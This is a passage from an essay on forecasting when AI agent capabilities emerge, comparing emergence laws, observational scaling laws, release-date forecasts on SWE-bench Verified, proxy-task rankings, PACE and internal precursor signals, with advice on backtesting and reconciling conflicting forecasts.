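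A backtest for agents should fit the law to small models and check it on larger ones from the same series, as Snell and colleagues did with OpenLLaMA. The first difficulty is finding a suitable series. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi was designed as a series of increasing size with the same data recipe throughout. Its models range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, but the largest solves only 25.9% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They are probably too weak for software repair, though they might be adequate for tasks with one or two tool calls.

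Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, looks more promising for software tasks. In *MobileLLM-R2*'s tests, the instruction-following 7B version solved 0.6% of SWE-bench Verified, or three tasks. The family also has a 32B model. Researchers would first have to show that the smaller base models have basic agent capability and that the prompted 32B base model clears the ten-task threshold. They should run all prompted and finetuned models in the same scaffold, one that base models can operate, so that trouble with the format isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

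Four small checkpoints with well-spaced losses would be a sensible minimum, because fits to three often failed. With the fifteen training sets suggested earlier for each checkpoint, the forecaster would have 60 finetuned models. Testing each once on 500 tasks would take 30,000 attempts, which is a large project for a university group but a small one for a company that trains such models.

He et al. found that new repositories, websites and applications help more than new tasks in familiar ones. A random set of 125 tasks will usually come from fewer repositories than a set of 4,000, so part of the apparent effect of $D$ may come from variety. The forecaster should therefore also record how many repositories each training set covers.

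The weaker models may also need more careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried random training settings on very small models and measured how often the loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, the chance that ten random tries all miss that range is about 44% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger. These results are for pretraining, and models with billions of parameters may be less sensitive to the settings. But if a forecaster tunes the settings on the strongest checkpoint and reuses them for the weakest, the weakest may score too low, which would make the fitted slope too steep.

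Several pretraining runs at each size would also help. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores on Delphi with an average error of 3.3 percentage points when they averaged over several random starting points, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size. Their method gives models hints instead of finetuning them, but chance differences between runs also affect an emergence law fitted to one run at each size. Where extra runs cost too much, the forecaster can at least say that the interval doesn't include this variation.

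One large model past the onset isn't enough to locate the onset precisely. Suppose the best small model has a loss of 2.0 nats and scores zero when prompted, and the next available model has a loss of 1.6 nats and scores 12%. The true onset could be almost anywhere in that 0.4-nat range, which is four times the error that Snell and colleagues allow. Prompting checkpoints from the larger run, spaced about 0.05 nats apart, would narrow the range. A second large run would show how much the onset varies by chance.

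No part of the forecast can use data from the larger models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of models with 20 to 680 million parameters, gives a good procedure for ensuring this. It leaves out all the runs of one size, including the pretraining runs used to fit the loss curve, and refits everything from the rest. It treats the error on the largest size as the best guide to how large the error might be for still larger models. Leaving out a middle size is an easier test, because the fit has data from both smaller and larger models.

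For an emergence law, this means fixing the formula, the threshold, $D_0$ and the method for computing the interval before anyone looks at the large models' prompted scores. This is hard on a well-known benchmark because scores are already published, so a new set of tasks would be better. The forecaster should also publish refits with parts of the data left out, since such refits showed that the CommonsenseQA forecast was partly lucky.

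A single correct forecast wouldn't show much, since a guess halfway between the small and large models might be just as close. The backtest needs several onsets, spread over a range clearly wider than the allowed error, and the law has to be more accurate than that guess across them. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human, and making a forecast for each group, would give more onsets from one model family. The groups would share models, so their errors would be related, and at least one separate family would still be needed.

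If 90% intervals are accurate, at least four of five independent onsets will fall inside them about 92% of the time. If the intervals actually contain the onset only half the time, this will happen about 19% of the time. Five onsets are therefore enough to detect badly overconfident intervals, but not to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. The forecaster should also convert each error into training compute, because an error of 0.1 nats can be as large as the whole lead.

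## Checking the forecast against methods that need no finetuning

Nobody has backtested an emergence law on agents, so it makes sense to compare its forecast with one from a method that works differently. Several such methods exist, and most need much less compute than finetuning a grid of models. Their main weakness is that most work only once some model has scored above the floor.

### Agent scores from ordinary benchmarks

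In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the fact that models that do well on one ordinary benchmark tend to do well on others. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captures nearly 80% of the variation, and three together capture about 97%.

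These three numbers, written $S$, replace pretraining loss as the scale axis. The law for a harder benchmark is

$$\text{error rate} = h\,\sigma(\beta^{\top}S+\alpha), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve and $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $h$ are constants to fit. The floor score is $1-h$. Ruan and colleagues keep $h$ between 0.8 and 1, so the floor can't exceed 20%, and a benchmark like the airline section of τ-bench, where doing nothing scores 38%, would need rescaling first. Within a family, the components rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so a forecaster can pool them, which is hard to do with loss.

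To forecast agent performance, Ruan and colleagues used published scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They held out the best 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the law to the rest. The predictions for the held-out models were close to their actual scores, even though the other models scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had a large weight in both fits, which suggests that programming skill matters a lot for agents.

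This is better evidence on agents than any the emergence law has so far. But to predict GPT-4's agent score, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks. Their law therefore estimates how a finished model would do as an agent. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must also predict its ordinary scores, for example from its training compute.

Ruan and colleagues also tested four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. They fitted the law to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and it predicted the scores of larger models much more accurately than a law based on compute. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up on models released afterwards, including Llama 3.1 405B. However, they describe the weak models in these fits as "only slightly above random", which is still above the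 floor. On the two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models in the fit were already near perfect.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to scores just above the floor. Suppose capability is a single number, and models at 1 and 2 on this scale solve 5 and 15 of 500 tasks. The curve through these two points gives 47% for a model at 5. If the weaker model had solved 2 tasks instead of 5, which could happen by chance, the forecast would be 93%. If neither model had solved any, a curve that starts rising at 3 would fit as well as one that starts rising at 30, so an observational law can't forecast onset when every model is at the floor.

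### Forecasting from release dates

Developers often keep training compute secret, but everyone knows when a model came out. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast agent scores from release dates in two steps:

$$\text{Elo} = c\,t+d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e\cdot\text{Elo}+f)$$

Here $t$ is the release date and Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fit the straight line to the best models of their time and the logistic curve to all models.

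They compared six versions of this approach on 38 models and six non-agentic benchmarks. Predicting Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Using the main component from Ruan and colleagues' analysis instead of Elo reduced this to 8.2, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model. Replacing release date with training compute raised the error to 19.7 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

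Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in the same simple scaffold, which had a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They call the forecast from these runs "low elicitation" because they did little to get the best out of the models. For a "high elicitation" forecast, they added the best published results from any scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

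For January 2026, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Their introduction gives slightly different figures, 55% and 85%.

### How the forecast turned out

| Event on SWE-bench Verified | Forecast in February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in a simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54–55% | about 76% |
| Best score in any scaffold, January 2026 | 85–87% | 80.9% |
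| 90% in any scaffold | March 2026 | by April 2026 |
| 90% in a simple scaffold | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

The high-elicitation forecast did well. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in early February, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page, so the forecast was four to six points too high. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% by April 2026, according to insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is within about a month of the forecast date for 90% and well inside the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. A group of 15 human forecasters did slightly worse, with a joint estimate of 7 January 2026 on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024).

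The low-elicitation forecast was about 21 points too low. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results for a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command shell. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released by the end of 2025, each scored 76.4%. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports 76.8% for Opus 4.5 on another shell-only leaderboard. The best score in Vals AI's scaffold was 97% by September 2026, sixteen months before Pimpale and colleagues expected 90%.

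A different scaffold probably doesn't explain the error, since Vals AI's scaffold has fewer tools than the one Pimpale and colleagues used. Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per task on average, half of what they allowed, although their limit of 50 messages might have stopped some runs. A change in how companies train models is a more likely cause. Nearly all the models in the fit came from a period when progress depended mostly on pretraining, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason at length could make their forecasts too low. According to Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of them already believed this when they published.

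The forecast gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds was at least 30 points, but the actual gap for Opus 4.5 was 4.5 points. Scaffolds used to add steps such as writing a test before fixing a bug, and newer models apparently take many of these steps without help.

Even a simple scaffold changes over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, after which retested models scored significantly higher.

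The outcome is also weak evidence about predicting onset. Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast when the best agents already solved over 60% of the tasks. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, they had scores for only eight models, and their 95% interval for reaching human-expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They couldn't have fitted the logistic curve if no model had scored above the floor.

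### Ranking training runs before they can use tools

Zhang and colleagues aim to predict which of several training runs will produce the best tool user, while none of the models can yet use tools. They do this with proxy tasks, which are ordinary tests on which early checkpoints already show differences. Each proxy task $j$ gets a weight

$$w_j \propto \text{alignment}_j \times f\!\left(\frac{\text{variance between training datasets}}{\text{variance between random shuffles}}\right)$$

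Alignment is the correlation, across public models, between scores on the proxy task and scores on T-Eval, a test of tool use. The ratio in brackets, which Zhang and colleagues call consistency, is measured on small models trained for the purpose. It is high if changing the training data affects the score much more than chance does, and $f$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The ratio is 51 on CHID, a Chinese reading test, but only 0.9 on OCNLI, an inference test, where changing the training data affects the score no more than chance does. The weighted sum of a checkpoint's proxy scores gives its predicted rank.

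Zhang and colleagues tested this at 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on six training setups, which combined three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules. At the end of pretraining, the prediction correctly ordered all 15 pairs of setups on T-Eval for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Ranking by perplexity got six pairs wrong for the smaller model and eight for the larger.

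After 0.5 trillion of 3.6 trillion tokens, the prediction got 5 of 15 pairs wrong for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, 7B model. Three pairs had tied scores and couldn't be ranked, because the two learning-rate schedules were still identical at that point. The prediction ranked all the other 7B pairs correctly with 86% of the training still to come. This gives a lot of advance notice for choosing between datasets, which is one of the uses Snell and colleagues suggest for the emergence law.

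Some of the order behind the perfect score at the end of training could be due to chance, because each setup was run only once and some scores were very close. For the 1.8B model, two of the pairs differed by only 0.05 and 0.03 points on the proxy tasks, and all six setups scored between 21.9% and 23.9% on T-Eval.

The method works for candidate models at the floor, but it needs other models that can already use tools to provide T-Eval scores to correlate with. It also depends partly on finetuning, because the scores it predicts come from models finetuned on function calls. It produces a ranking and doesn't estimate the loss or date at which a prompted model would start to use tools.

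### A hundred short questions in place of an agent test

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's agent score from its answers to 100 short questions. APTBench makes its questions from agent trajectories, whereas PACE picks them from 19 existing tests of skills such as planning, following instructions and calling tools. It favours questions that calibration models with higher agent scores are more likely to answer correctly. Some of these questions must also capture the main differences between models across the whole pool. A regression then converts a new model's answers into a predicted score.

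Song and colleagues tested PACE on 14 recent models and four agentic benchmarks, leaving out one model at a time. On average, the error was 3.8 percentage points and the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was also lower, at 0.67.

The error is small partly because the models had similar scores. Twelve of the 14 also appear in Vals AI's results, where they all score between 67.6% and 78.2%. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other eleven would give an error of about 3 points. This comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but PACE seems only moderately better than guessing the average on this benchmark.

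The choice of questions is also odd, since 65 of the 100 used for SWE-bench Verified test image understanding, although the benchmark contains no images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions best distinguish the leading models from one another. That is good enough for estimating another leading model's score, but there is little reason to expect questions about images to show when a weak model will first repair software.

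PACE is cheap to use because most of its short questions cost less than two cents each, whereas running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595. But PACE can't forecast onset, because if every calibration model scores zero, the regression predicts zero for every new model.

### Signals that appear before the ability

Two other approaches measure what a model computes instead of whether it succeeds. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. They combine measures such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the right next step a high probability, so these measures can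 differ between models that all score zero.

On six hard reasoning benchmarks, the best combination of measures ranked 18 models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. In a separate test on training runs, the measures helped predict accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. Nobody seems to have tried this on agents, but a successful trajectory could serve as the expert solution. This would give a smooth measure of progress while success rates are still near zero, but it would not show what value the measure must reach before agents begin to succeed.

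In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) monitors a specific change inside the model to forecast when it will be able to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads rely on a simpler precursor, a head that attends to the previous token.

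Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random starting points. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the timing of the two events had a rank correlation of 0.977 across runs. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs with a wider model and with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of 20 runs.

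False alarms were a serious problem. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, then trained ten models in which induction heads couldn't form, and the precursor appeared in all ten. Also requiring a slight, simultaneous improvement in copying removed these false alarms, but someone watching for an unfamiliar ability might not know which second signal to require.

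The 975-step gap doesn't carry over to other settings either. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a median of 84% of the way to the ability, and Howe used five new runs to confirm a rule based on this fraction. If an ability appeared on day 100 of a training run, the warning would come on about day 84. This is a lead of about 1.2 times in compute, shorter than any of the emergence law's leads in the original backtest.

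Howe's rule is the only one of these methods that predicts when an ability will appear in a model still at the floor. It is also the furthest from agent tasks. Howe's models are tiny, the language is artificial, and the ability has a precursor that researchers already understood. Nobody has found such a precursor for repairing software, which probably depends on many mechanisms. Howe also calibrated the rule on runs in which the ability appeared and checked it on runs in which it couldn't, whereas a company usually trains its largest model only once.

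### The methods compared

| Method | What must exist already | Cost | Lead | Output | Works if all models are at the floor? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence law | Small models with basic agent capability, and training trajectories | High: about 60 finetuned models and 30,000 agent attempts | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute on ordinary benchmarks; unknown for agents | Loss at onset | Yes, if finetuning lifts several above it | The forecast depends on the formula and on a few runs |
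| Observational law | Varied models, some above the floor | Low: test scores for 10 to 20 models | None, unless the next model's ordinary scores are also forecast | Agent score of a given model | No | Low scores barely determine the slope |
| Release date and Elo | Dated models, some well above the floor | Moderate: 17 models run as agents | 11 months in the one agent forecast | Best score at a given date | No | New training methods break the trend |
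| Tool-use proxy tasks | Comparable training runs, and other models that can use tools | Moderate: eight small models to set the weights | Up to 86% of a training run for data choices | Ranking of runs | Yes, for the runs being ranked | No date, and close rankings may be noise |
| PACE | Similar models with known agent scores | Very low: 100 short questions | None | Agent score of a finished model | No | New models unlike the calibration set |
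| Expert-solution measures | Expert solutions | Very low: one pass over each solution | Up to 18 times the compute, on reasoning tasks | Ranking, or later accuracy | Partly: a ranking but no onset | No known threshold for success |
| Internal precursors | A known precursor, and runs in which the ability appeared | Low for tiny models; unknown for large ones | About 1.2 times the compute | Training step at onset | Yes | No known precursors for agent abilities |

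### When two forecasts disagree

An emergence law applies to a prompted base model, while a forecast from release dates applies to the best system anyone has released, after reinforcement learning and in whatever scaffold the forecaster chose. If the release-date forecast is a year earlier, the two could both be right, because later training could account for the difference. To compare them, the forecaster also has to convert both to the same threshold, such as ten solved tasks out of 500.

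If the forecasts do concern the same event, the next question is how much data each method had. When every model scores zero, a date from an observational law or a release-date curve comes from the forecaster's assumptions, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the emergence law. But when several models already score between 2% and 10%, those scores are direct evidence about prompted models, and I expect an observational law fitted to them to be more reliable than an extrapolation from finetuned models.

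When two methods disagree, a developer can often settle the question by testing a model whose loss lies between their forecasts. Suppose one method predicts that the ability will emerge at a loss of 1.9 nats and the other predicts 1.7. A checkpoint from the next training run with a loss of 1.8 nats should show the ability if the first forecast is right and still score at the floor if the second is. Prompting that checkpoint on 500 tasks takes far less compute than finetuning another grid of models.

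Past scores are sometimes consistent with conflicting forecasts. METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete have roughly followed an exponential curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same measurements and forecasts a plateau in the near future. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and extends a straight line, which corresponds to task lengths doubling about every five months. Which forecast is right depends largely on whether developers find another improvement as large as reasoning, and that can't be determined from past scores. In such cases the forecaster should publish both dates with the assumption behind each, because averaging them could produce a date that neither method supports.

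Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share an assumption. Emergence laws, observational laws and release-date curves all assume that future models will turn general capability into agent skill much as past ones did. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified failed when that relationship changed, and a second method fitted to the same generation of models could easily have been wrong for the same reason. For a dangerous ability, it is therefore safer to plan around the earliest forecast with no identifiable fault and to start preparing somewhat before that date.
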